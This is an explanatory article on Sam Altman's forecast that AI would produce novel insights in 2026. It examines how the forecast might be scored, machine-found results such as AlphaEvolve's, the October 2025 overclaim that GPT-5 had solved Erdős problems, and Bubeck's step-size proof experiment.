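# The forecast that AI would produce novel insights in 2026

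## What Altman predicted and how it could be scored

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights." The prediction appeared in *The Gentle Singularity*, a short essay about the approach of AI more capable than people, which he published on his personal blog. People have argued for years over whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, can add anything new to the writing they learn from or can only rearrange it.

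Altman's sentence about 2026 comes between similar ones about 2025 and 2027. He said that 2025 had brought agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps) that could do "real cognitive work", and that 2027 "may" bring robots that do jobs in the physical world. He gave no definition, threshold or judge for any of the three claims, so whether the 2026 forecast came true depends a good deal on how one reads it.

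### Reading the sentence

Altman's "likely" means odds better than even, but he gave no exact probability. The word is stronger than the "may" in his robot forecast, but if no novel insights arrived in 2026, that alone wouldn't prove his odds wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen.

Altman more plausibly used "arrival" to mean the point at which a thing starts to work well enough for people to rely on it than its first appearance anywhere. The second reading fits badly with the line about 2025, because companies were already selling coding agents in 2024. If "arrival" means the same thing in the 2026 forecast, one lucky result would not be enough. The word "can" supports a looser standard, because it concerns what a system is able to do. Taken literally, it would require only a single clear success, however many failures came before.

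The word "systems" is loose. Elsewhere in the essay it refers to OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3, but it could equally mean a model inside larger search software, or a team of models. Only "figure out" clearly excludes anything. A program that finds an already published answer has not figured it out, though such literature retrieval is often useful.

Altman did not define "novel insights". A result can be new to the person who asked, to specialists, or to everybody. "Insight" is more ambiguous still, because it can mean a true statement or someone's understanding of why it is true. That difference matters in practice. In *The Mathocalypse*, written in October 2026 about 372 papers that OpenAI had just released, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected uses to follow "if and when" the relevant mathematicians understood the papers' ideas.

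The forecast also lacks the word "scientific". The omission looks accidental, since Altman used "insights" twice more in the essay and put "scientific" before it both times. One of those passages describes the "hard-won" ideas that led to GPT-4 and o3, which would be a very high standard if applied to the forecast. The essay is largely about scientific progress, with high-energy physics and materials science among its examples, so a reader could reasonably expect discoveries about nature. Read strictly, though, the wording could also cover a clever fix for a company's supply chain. BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025) reports that, at a San Francisco conference about a week before the essay, Altman predicted agents that would help discover new knowledge or "figure out solutions to business problems".

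### The same forecast in other words

Altman and OpenAI made roughly this prediction at least five times in 2025, but the scale of the predicted discoveries varied. At an investors' event that spring, Altman expected 2026 to be a year of "AIs discovering new stuff", and added that AIs might make, or help people to make, "some very large scientific discoveries". He called this an off-the-cuff guess a moment later, according to the transcript in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025). In San Francisco on 2 June, the prediction was more modest, referring to "limited cases" and "some small ways". The essay that followed didn't specify a scale.

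The autumn forecasts are more careful. In October, Altman spoke of "small new discoveries" by 2026 and possibly "big ones" by 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. On 6 November, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries." It was fairly confident of "more significant discoveries" from 2028 onward, though it said it could be wrong.

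The November wording is the most useful for scoring because it specifies how big the discoveries should be and what would count as ahead of schedule. But its description of systems that discover new knowledge "either autonomously, or by making people more effective" is broad enough to include a good deal of ordinary software. The post's estimate of size proved too cautious. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), from August, already covered ten long-standing problems.

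OpenAI did set itself one related target with a definition. In autumn 2025 it announced that it wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026. That September, according to Fortune (2026), the company considered the goal met by its own metrics and defined the intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction". This is a much better target than "novel insights" because people can at least argue about whether a given system meets it. Even so, the definition seems flexible. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East in October 2025, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also wanted the intern to propose follow-on experiments reliably, and the 2026 definition does not mention them.

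### Reasoning models, Erdős problems and Lean

Most of the evidence on the forecast comes from mathematics, and most of it from reasoning models. A language model produces text one fragment at a time, picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Early chatbots began their answers immediately. A reasoning model, the kind OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, first writes out a long stretch of working, in which it may try an approach, drop it and start another, and then gives an answer. Developers train these models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforce the working that leads to correct answers.

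This favours some subjects over others. Andy Beam of Lila Sciences, a startup that runs automated laboratories, complained in Tech Brew's *Lila Sciences aims to build AI that thinks outside the box* (2025) that work on reasoning models concentrates on "easy-to-verify domains like math and coding". It also makes computing time more important, because a model can work longer on one problem or make many separate attempts at it. According to BigDATAwire, Altman told the San Francisco audience that repeated attempts at hard problems already gave much better answers, and that a business able to use a thousand times more computing power on each problem would get "some amazing results". Repeated attempts also make a forecast harder to score, because a published success may leave out a large number of failures.

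An open problem is a question that, as far as anyone can tell, nobody has answered. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) wrote about 1,500 papers and posed many problems, some with a cash prize for the solver. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Britain, has gathered more than 1,000 of these Erdős problems on a website that marks each one as open or solved. Specialists have failed to solve some of them for generations, while others are passing remarks in old survey papers that perhaps nobody has looked at since. Bloom lists a problem as open when he knows of no solution, and in October 2025 several problems listed this way turned out to have published solutions.

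The minimum overlap problem is a typical example. It involves splitting the whole numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two groups of equal size, A and B, and subtracting each member of B from each member of A. The goal is to find the split that makes the most common difference occur as few times as possible. For large *n*, that lowest possible count is about *n* times a constant, for which mathematicians know only upper and lower bounds. Any particular split gives an upper bound, so a better split is progress even if it comes with no theory.

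It is often hard to tell whether a proof is correct. Models write fluent arguments with gaps in them, and human referees miss errors. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step, and a proof that its checker accepts is a formal proof. For practical purposes, this check establishes whether the conclusion follows. It does not establish whether the Lean version faithfully represents the original question, or whether the theorem is new or worth proving.

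### What machines had found before June 2025

Computers were producing new mathematics long before Altman's essay. In 1996, an automated theorem prover, which was not a language model, settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra. The computer scientist Ernest Davis includes it in a short list of such cases. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024), he cited it to counter the excitement over FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that was at least partly a language model.

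*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies FunSearch to the cap set problem. The problem concerns strings of *n* digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different strings form a line if, in every position, their three digits add up to a multiple of three. A cap set is a collection of strings that contains no line, and the goal is to find the largest one for a given *n*. Mathematicians know the exact answer for strings of up to six digits. For longer strings they have only bounds, and for eight digits there are far too many collections to try them all.

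The researchers wrote a simple program that goes through the strings in order of priority and keeps each one that does not complete a line. They left the rule for setting the priorities blank for the language model to fill in. The model received two of the better rules so far and wrote a third. The software then ran the new rule, counted the strings in the resulting cap set and, if the rule worked, added it to the pool for later rounds. Over a run, the model produced about a million rules. One of them built a cap set of 512 strings in eight dimensions, where the old record was 496.

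Romera-Paredes and colleagues argued that beating the best known result on an established problem is a clear sign that the answer did not come from the training data. This seems right, provided that the earlier result really was the best known. It is harder to say whether the language model figured anything out. Davis pointed out that the model was never told what problem it was working on. It was repeatedly given two snippets of code and generated a similar third, which Davis took as a sign of remarkably shallow mathematical understanding.

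The project did produce something closer to an insight. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team, read a program that FunSearch had produced for a related task and saw in it a symmetry that nobody had known about. He used the symmetry to narrow the search. FunSearch had just raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with the number of digits, from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the narrower search raised it to 2.2202. Davis thought this was the most interesting part and gave Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit. That figure is debatable because the symmetry was in the machine's code, but a person noticed it and saw how to use it.

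Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch, on 14 May 2025, less than a month before Altman's essay. AlphaEvolve rewrites whole programs of up to several hundred lines, while FunSearch rewrote a single function of ten or twenty. It also needs only thousands of samples instead of millions. Google DeepMind ran it on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known answer in roughly 75% of them and improved on it in 20%, according to the company's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

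One of the improvements concerns the kissing number, which is the maximum number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions and unknown in 11. The best known arrangement in 11 dimensions had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593. The program had to produce a fixed number of directions in which to place the spheres, and the score measured how far the arrangement was from a valid one. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), once the error was below about 10<sup>-20</sup>, simple mathematical results could turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. A group of AI agents soon reached 594, as *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes.

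The extra sphere was a small gain, and some of AlphaEvolve's others were smaller. It lowered the upper bound on Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 0.380927 to 0.380924, according to a table in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026). A more striking result was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, called it the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

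A person decides what to look for and supplies a function that scores every candidate, and AlphaEvolve searches for candidates that score highly. Tasks that need experiments done by hand are out of its scope because a program can't grade them.

If a novel insight is any correct result that nobody had before, the forecast was already true on the day Altman published it. The November 2025 forecast of "very small discoveries" was also already true, because AlphaEvolve had made such discoveries in May. To work as a forecast, Altman's sentence needs a stricter meaning. The most natural one is that a general-purpose model, unlike FunSearch or AlphaEvolve, would take a question in ordinary words and return an argument, without an expert supplying a scoring function or a half-written program.

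### The doubters of 2025

The best-known sceptic that year was Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. *The Einstein AI model* was his reply to Dario Amodei, rather than to Altman. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, had published an essay that imagined AI doing a century of science in five or ten years. Wolf wrote that current trends would instead lead to "a country of yes-men on servers".

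Wolf's argument starts from the experience of being a straight-A student, good at guessing where the professor was heading, and then being shocked to turn out a mediocre researcher. Wolf argued that exams reward the expected answer, while important discoveries tend to come from people who doubt it, as Copernicus did. Wolf's modern example was CRISPR, which biologists had long regarded as part of the immune system of bacteria before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. In Wolf's view, AI developers were building better exam-takers and measuring them with harder exams. Wolf granted that models held an enormous amount of knowledge, but wrote that they "haven't generated any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts".

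Wolf put the point more bluntly in an interview with Nolan (2025) ten days after Altman's essay, *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*. "Models are just trying to predict the most likely thing," he said, and in science "asking the question is the hard part". He added that the answer is often quite obvious once someone has asked the question.

This may hold up as a general description of science, but it is a strange claim about mathematics, because anyone can read the more than one thousand Erdős problems, and the answers to many of them have been far from obvious. Wolf seems to have seen this difficulty. In a postscript to the essay, Wolf predicted that AI would soon produce at least one proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said that this would not count as a breakthrough. For Wolf, a breakthrough in mathematics would be something like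 a link between unrelated fields that opens up a new area of research, just as a breakthrough in the board game Go would be inventing the game. Solving problems from someone else's list therefore could not prove Wolf wrong, however many were solved. This makes the position hard to test, though it concerns an ability that solving listed problems does not measure.

Kenneth Stanley reached a similar view after about two decades of work on algorithms that look for novelty instead of pursuing a fixed goal. Stanley now leads a team at Lila Sciences that applies them to research. Shortly before Altman's essay came out, Stanley told Tech Brew that creativity in AI is "not something that happens reliably right now." Reasoning models solve problems they are given, which Stanley called "somewhat orthogonal" to having an interesting idea when nobody has set a problem. Lila sells an alternative, which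 is a reason to discount these comments somewhat. Its website's account of Stanley's work compares much of machine learning to climbing the nearest hill and getting stuck at the top of a low one. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do climb towards a score that people chose. But FunSearch also kept several separate populations of programs to avoid getting stuck, so its designers had recognized at least part of the problem.

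Stanley qualified the claim with "reliably" and "right now", so it is compatible with occasional creativity in 2025 and much more in 2026. Wolf also hedged, with "if we just continue on current trends".

A third response concerned the wording of the forecasts. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a line-by-line response to the essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects AI to become very powerful and is alarmed by it, called the forecasts for 2026 and 2027 "a bold prediction", subject to the "may" in one of them and to how one defines phrases like "novel insights". This complaint matters most for scoring, because Altman could point to a new theorem and Wolf to the absence of a new Copernicus without contradicting each other.

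### Seven questions to ask of a result

Philosophers of science have begun to take such phrases apart. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, list understanding, curiosity, surprise, interest, creativity and novelty as separate aims, each of which would need its own definition before anyone could build a machine to pursue it. "Novel insight" could stand for almost any mixture of these. A claimed example can pass some of the tests below and fail others:

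- Was the result unknown to everyone, or only to the person who asked?
- Did the system derive it, or did it find or remember an answer that was already in print?
- Whose idea was it, the machine's or that of the people who set it to work?
- Was the method original, or a known technique in a new place?
- Does the result matter to people who work in the field?
- Does anyone understand why it is true?
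- Can AI systems do the same outside mathematics, where a computer cannot check the answer?

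## October 2025: problems listed as open that had already been solved

Thomas Bloom's website can list a problem as open decades after somebody solved it, because "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5, released that August, had "found solutions" to ten such problems, and many readers took this to mean that the model had solved them.

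The site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open at the end of that month. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* is a collection of case studies by OpenAI staff and outside scientists. In it, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) took "open" to mean roughly that at least one professional mathematician had looked online for a published solution and failed to find one. Erdős's questions and their answers are scattered across a great many papers. Mehtaab Sawhney, a Columbia University mathematician who co-wrote the collection's section on Erdős problems, spent some time on problem 490 as a graduate student and described it to fellow students as a beautiful problem. He eventually came across a 1976 paper that solved it, but its title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", didn't identify the problem.

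Regular users of the site knew that some problems listed as open had already been solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 problems moved from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and that some of those solutions were already years old.

### From one find to ten

Sawhney was browsing the site in October when he noticed problem 339, which seemed to him too straightforward to still be open, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* The problem takes a set of whole numbers, A, such that every large enough whole number is a sum of at most *r* members of A. It asks whether the sums of exactly *r* different members must make up a positive proportion of all whole numbers. Erdős and Ronald Graham had raised it in a 100-page paper full of other questions. About 700 later works cite that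 paper, so checking them by hand would have taken a very long time. Sawhney gave a screenshot of the problem's page to GPT-5 Pro, the version of GPT-5 that reasons longest before answering, and it found a published solution on the first try.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, then posted the news on X. He called GPT-5 Pro "superhuman at literature search" and wrote that it had "solved" problem 339 (the quotation marks are his) "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". Nobody could reasonably have read this as announcing a new proof. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) dates the post to 12 October, but Bubeck later gave the date as 11 October.

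Sawhney had meanwhile contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and together they put all of the site's open problems to GPT-5. Sellke posted the outcome: thousands of queries had turned up solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and "significant partial progress" on eleven more. (Bubeck and colleagues later counted ten cases of partial progress, and listed the eleventh, problem 1041, as a corrected misprint.)

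Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, repeated the claim in different words: "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems." He added that it had made progress on 11 others and that all of them had been "open for decades". He probably posted this on 17 or 18 October. The critic Gary Marcus, in *Erdosgate*, dated Bubeck's announcement of the ten solutions to a Friday, which would be 17 October, and Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, placed the blunder "over the weekend".

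Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) quotes him as saying, "GPT-5 found references, which solved these problems, that I personally was unaware of." Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wrote, "This is embarrassing." Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, joked, "Hoisted by their own GPTards". Hassabis and LeCun worked for OpenAI's competitors, but Bloom did not, and his reply was enough to settle the matter.

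Weil deleted his post. Bubeck deleted his Friday post the next day and said that people had misunderstood him, which Marcus did not believe. Nusca also reports apologies from OpenAI staff who had spread the claim. In a longer post the following week, which Marcus quotes, Bubeck acknowledged that he had caused "a lot of unnecessary confusion" and said that his excitement was "not about AIs discovering new results on their own". He wrote that he had meant the line about problem 339 as a joke but now saw that the moment called for "a more serious tone".

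Bubeck, Sellke and Weil claimed different things, though press accounts tend to conflate their posts. Bubeck's post on problem 339 was true and clear. Sellke's was also true, but only readers who knew how Bloom used the word "open" could tell what it meant. Weil's was false, because the problems were not "previously unsolved". They had not all been "open for decades" either, since Erdős and two co-authors published problem 1043 in 1958 and the answer appeared in 1961. The Decoder judged Bubeck more harshly, because he knew exactly what GPT-5 had contributed and still chose the ambiguous phrase "found solutions".

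Weil may simply have misread Sellke, since a careless reader could easily take "listed as open" to mean "unsolved". But solving ten open Erdős problems at once would have been far beyond anything a language model had done by then, and Weil could have asked the colleagues who had run the search.

### How GPT-5 found the papers

Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 a link to each problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress, even though the problem was labeled "open". They also used GPT-5 to filter the answers. Searching by problem number would not find older work, because Bloom's site had introduced the numbers only recently. A mathematician doing this search would usually follow long chains of citations or try to guess the right search phrase.

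The phrase would have been hard to guess for problem 515. The problem concerns entire functions, which are functions of a complex number that are differentiable everywhere. Erdős asked whether, for every entire function *f* that is not a polynomial, there is a path to infinity along which *f* grows so fast that the integral of |*f*|<sup>−λ</sup> is finite for every positive number λ. A theorem from 1984 implies that there is. But the theorem concerns integrals of e<sup>−*F*</sup>, where *F* is a subharmonic function, meaning that its value at the centre of any circle is no greater than its average around the circle. The logarithm of |*f*| is subharmonic, and if *F* is λ times that logarithm, e<sup>−*F*</sup> equals |*f*|<sup>−λ</sup>, which is what Erdős wanted to integrate.

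The 1984 paper mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. The logarithm of *f* is minus infinity wherever *f* is zero, so the theorem applies only if the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows such points. GPT-5 pointed Sawhney and Sellke to passages that made the intended definition clear. It later found a 256-page survey that had already mentioned the connection on page 27.

For problem 750, GPT-5 had to add a step of its own. The problem concerns graphs, which are networks of points with lines between some of them. An independent set is a group of points with no lines between them. Sawhney and Sellke considered a weaker version of the question, which asks whether there is a graph that needs infinitely many colours if joined points must differ in colour, but in which any *m* points include an independent set of nearly *m*/2. In 1982, Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi had proved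 that there are graphs needing infinitely many colours in which any *m* points include nearly *m* that form a bipartite graph, one whose points fall into two independent sets. GPT-5 found their paper and observed that the larger of the two sets must contain at least half of those points, which answers the weaker question. Bubeck and colleagues call this deduction easy, and believe that the model made it without having read it anywhere. The result was only partial progress on problem 750, which remained open.

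Christian Pommerenke had answered Problem 1043 in 1961, in a place where few people would look. The problem concerns the region of the plane where |*f*(*z*)| is at most 1, for a polynomial *f* whose leading coefficient is 1. For *f*(*z*) = *z*, this region is a disc of radius 1, and its shadow on any straight line has length 2. The question is whether every such region has a shadow of length at most 2 on some line. Pommerenke showed that the answer is no, with a region whose shadows are all longer than 2.386. He also proved that every such region has a shadow shorter than about 3.3 on some line. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1043* records both the negative answer and this bound.

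Pommerenke answered the question in a brief remark between two theorems, and even the reviewer for MathSciNet, the standard database of mathematical papers, overlooked it. Most of the work is in an earlier paper he wrote in German. GPT-5 translated and explained its proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

### Was it only a search engine?

Olson wrote that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". The second half of this is wrong, because GPT-5 supplied the references and Weil's post left them out. Marcus wrote that the model had merely "crawled the web" for solutions to solved problems, though he admitted he was oversimplifying slightly. This fairly describes what the project set out to do, but it omits the change of vocabulary in problem 515 and the extra step in problem 750, neither of which an ordinary search engine would have handled,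 since it matches words.

Bubeck and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they credit GPT-5 with "a genuine understanding of mathematics" on the strength of these cases. It is a classical fact that the logarithm of |*f*| is subharmonic, and the deduction in problem 750 takes one line. A graduate student with the right papers could probably have done both. But GPT-5 clearly did better at finding those papers than the people who had tried and failed.

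Bloom, the person best placed to judge, corrected Weil, but in the same exchange he called the model's ability to search the literature "already useful and impressive enough". Metz reports in *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can* that Bloom later told the New York Times he would never have found the German paper on his own.

Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references among the tool's answers, but it sometimes overstated partial progress. In the same collection, two computer scientists report that GPT-5 gave them an already published proof about clique-avoiding codes without citing the earlier publication. A literature search is still fairly safe to delegate, because a mathematician can read any paper the model names and see whether it answers the question. That usually takes much less time than checking a long new proof.

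Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the best-known living mathematicians, took a similar view. According to The Decoder, he expected AI's most immediate benefit to mathematics to come from speeding up tedious work such as literature searches, rather than from solving the hardest open problems. By March 2026 he was relying on AI in his own research. OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026) reports that searches that had once taken him hours or weeks now took minutes, which made the references in his papers fuller. OpenAI has an interest in publishing such an account, but it fits what happened on Bloom's site. According to Scientific American, AI tools helped get about 100 problems there marked as solved between October 2025 and February 2026, mostly by searching the literature. That is nearly as many as were marked as solved, by any means, in the 20 months before September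 2025, though the publicity had also brought far more people to the site.

### The same mistake at Christmas

Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had studied some mathematics before leaving college, spent December 2025 giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model. They were looking for new proofs rather than old papers. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 on Bloom's site. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a language model had fully autonomously resolved an Erdős problem that people had not already resolved.

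A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had answered the question himself, in a 1977 paper with Donald Newman. Erdős and Graham published the question in 1980, three years after that answer. The correction came from a team led by Google DeepMind. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's research agent, Aletheia, had already found the 1977 paper.

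A set B of roughly √*N* whole numbers can be enough to produce every whole number up to *N* as a sum of two of its members. The problem is whether the number of B's members up to *N* can always be negligible compared with √*N*, as *N* grows, if B needs to produce only the members of a sparse set A. Sparse here means that A's share of the whole numbers up to *N* shrinks to zero as *N* grows.

Erdős and Newman had proved that most sparse sets allow no such saving. For almost every choice of *n* numbers up to *N*, the set B needs at least *n*/log *N* or √*N*/2 members, whichever is smaller. If *n* is about *N*<sup>0.6</sup>, the smaller figure for large *N* is √*N*/2, so B still needs on the order of √*N* members even though the chosen numbers are a vanishing share of those up to *N*. This result covers one finite range at a time. To get an infinite set A, one combines collections like this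 from a series of ranges spaced very far apart. Erdős and Newman did not spell out that step and called it only a familiar process.

Barreto accepted the correction and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature. "As someone who has fallen for this twice now, it's quite gut-wrenching," he wrote, as quoted by Quanta Magazine. He later co-authored the Google DeepMind paper.

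Weil had described a successful search as if it were a proof. Barreto did have a proof from a model, but he wrongly thought it was the first. Feng and colleagues call this an honest oversight. It is harder to establish whether GPT-5.2 worked out the argument or had absorbed it in training, but the result was not new in either case.

Feng and colleagues say that mathematicians rarely duplicate one another in this way. They think it happens so often with AI and Erdős problems because many of the solutions were too simple to attract attention when people first found them. Their example is problem 1089, which a 1981 paper answers in a passing remark, apparently written without knowledge that Erdős had asked the question. People also overlook earlier results. In the same month as Weil's post, *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets* (Alexeev and Mixon, 2025) presented a counterexample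 to the conjecture in problem 707. Alexeev and Mixon had learned that Marshall Hall had published a different one three decades before Erdős first posed the problem. Because the oversight was so odd, they had ChatGPT write Lean proofs of both counterexamples as a precaution.

### What a failed search is worth

After October, Bloom, Tao and others also began to report on the site when GPT-5 and other models had looked for a solution to a problem and found none. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate" that the published literature probably contains no solution. These reports make the label "open" somewhat more informative than it was when it depended on what Bloom knew.

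One failed search by one model is weak evidence that a problem has no published solution. In October, Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 every problem then marked open. In December, Aletheia went through the 700 problems still marked open and found explicit published solutions to five of them. One was problem 333. A 1999 doctoral thesis had settled another, and a 1994 journal article had settled a third. At least four of the five were presumably on the site in October, judging by their numbers, so GPT-5 either missed those solutions or discarded them in its automatic filtering.

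Searches by several models are better, but experts in the field can still find things that all the models miss. The longest and most arduous step in Feng and colleagues' project was finding out whether the correct solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. They had expected the mathematics to be the difficult part. They at one point counted nine new autonomous solutions, but only five by the time they published. They describe five as an upper bound because someone might still find an older source.

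In January 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. Tao called it a milestone, but cautioned that the result was new only to the best of people's knowledge and that the literature contained similar results with similar proofs. He noted that in most earlier cases, somebody had later found a solution in print.

A problem's fame is probably a better safeguard than any search against wrongly listing it as open. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) accept that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and had been forgotten until the website revived them. They make an exception for three that AI solved in 2026, numbers 90, 146 and 183, because these were famous in their fields and many mathematicians had published partial results on them. If one of these had already been solved in print, the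 people working on it would have had to miss the solution. The October mistake therefore gives little reason to doubt such results, but it remains a serious worry for questions that Erdős asked only once, in passing.

### The episode as evidence about 2026

The ten solutions of October 2025 do not count towards Altman's forecast, because they came before 2026 and because GPT-5 looked them up rather than working them out. The closest to an exception is the one-line deduction for problem 750, which would be hard to call an insight.

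But GPT-5 had been told to look for existing solutions, so the search didn't test whether it could produce new proofs. In the same round of work, the model contributed a new idea to the solution of problem 848, alongside suggestions from people on the site. Olson read too much into the blunder by taking it as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". Weil's post was a good reason to check OpenAI's announcements, but it was weak evidence of what the company's models would be able to do a year later.

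Anyone who extrapolated from the October episode was soon wrong. The Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers (2026) recalled in May, in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, that it had at first been possible to laugh off the reports about Erdős problems, because many of the "solutions" were already in the literature. He was writing because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had just produced what he considered a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical help from him.

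## Telling a new derivation from a remembered one

Even without searching the web, a model can take a proof entirely from its training data, as GPT-5.2 may have done with problem 333. Altman's forecast was about systems that "figure out" insights, so a remembered proof would not count.

A rediscovery is the derivation of a known result by someone who hasn't looked it up. Contamination is the degree to which a problem's solution, or a closely related one, was already in the literature a model learned from. A rediscovery is good evidence that a model can reason its way to a result when contamination is low, but very little evidence when it is high.

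The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), distinguished two senses in which an idea can be new. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A child who notices unaided that adding consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, always gives a square number has been creative in the psychological sense but not the historical one, because people have known this for more than 2,000 years.

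Altman's forecast requires historical novelty, because a machine that only rediscovered theorems would add nothing to what people know. But even psychological novelty is hard to establish for a language model. Mathematicians can usually be trusted to say what they have read, whereas a model is trained on a large share of everything in print, its developers seldom publish a list, and its own account of where an idea came from is unreliable. To get around this problem, FunSearch's developers relied on the fact that a model can't have remembered a result that nobody had found before.

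### Bubeck's step-size experiment

On 20 August 2025, Sébastien Bubeck, whose posts about Erdős problems caused confusion that October, tried a cleaner experiment. It involved gradient descent, the most basic method for finding the lowest point of a function *f*. The method starts at a point *x* and repeatedly moves to *x* − η∇*f*(*x*), where the gradient ∇*f*(*x*) points in the steepest uphill direction and the step size η controls how far each move goes.

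The functions are convex and *L*-smooth. Convex means bowl-shaped, so a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. *L*-smooth means the gradient changes by at most *L* times the distance moved. A classical result is that the method converges on such functions if η is below 2/*L*.

*Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* (2025) addresses a question that, as far as Bubeck knew, nobody had asked before. The question is whether the curve joining the values of *f* after each step is also convex, meaning that no step reduces *f* by more than the step before it. For the parabola *Lx*²/2 it is, because each step of size η multiplies the value by the same factor, (1 − η*L*)². For other functions, the answer can depend on the step size. The paper's first version proved that the curve is convex for every step size up to 1/*L*, and gave an example in which it is not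 convex for any step size between 1.75/*L* and 2/*L*. The second version closed the gap by proving convexity up to 1.75/*L*.

Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and asked it to improve the condition on the step size without adding assumptions. After 17 minutes and 35 seconds, the model produced a proof that 1.5/*L* was enough, and Bubeck checked it.

The proof is short. Write *g* for the gradient at the current point, *g*′ for the gradient one step later, and Δ for the change *g*′ − *g*. Let *D* be the drop in *f* over the current step and *D*′ the drop over the next one. The aim is to show that *D* − *D*′ is never negative. A standard inequality for convex *L*-smooth functions puts a floor under the current drop (the dot is the inner product of two vectors, and ‖Δ‖ is the length of Δ):

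*D* ≥ η *g*·*g*′ + ‖Δ‖²/(2*L*)

Convexity alone puts a ceiling on the next drop:

*D*′ ≤ η‖*g*′‖²

Subtracting the ceiling from the floor, and writing *g*′ as *g* + Δ, gives

*D* − *D*′ ≥ −η *g*·Δ + (1/(2*L*) − η)‖Δ‖²

The awkward term is −η *g*·Δ. But −η*g* is exactly the step the method has just taken, and for these functions the inner product of a step with the resulting change in gradient is at least ‖Δ‖²/*L*, a property known as cocoercivity. Therefore

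*D* − *D*′ ≥ (1/*L* + 1/(2*L*) − η)‖Δ‖² = (3/(2*L*) − η)‖Δ‖²

and the right-hand side is not negative as long as η is at most 3/(2*L*), which is 1.5/*L*.

The case against recall is strong here. Bubeck chose the paper partly because it was too recent to be in GPT-5's training data, and he checked the record of the model's reasoning to make sure it had not searched the web. GPT-5's answer is also evidence against recall, since a model that remembered the paper's second version would presumably have given 1.75/*L*. Bubeck, writing with colleagues, describes GPT-5's proof as a more canonical variant of the first version's argument, whereas the human proof of 1.75/*L* needs a clever weighting of several inequalities so that certain terms cancel. The paper was also the first he tried, so he wasn't picking one success out of many attempts.

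Others would not call the result new, because the stronger theorem was already public and 1.5/*L* follows from it immediately. The OpenAI collection lists the experiment under "independent rediscovery". Bubeck argued that if the authors had had GPT-5 Pro when they finished their first version, it could have taken them about halfway to the second. He estimated that some experts could have found the improvement within hours and that most would have needed a few days. That seems a fair argument about speed, though Bubeck knew before he asked the model that a better bound existed.

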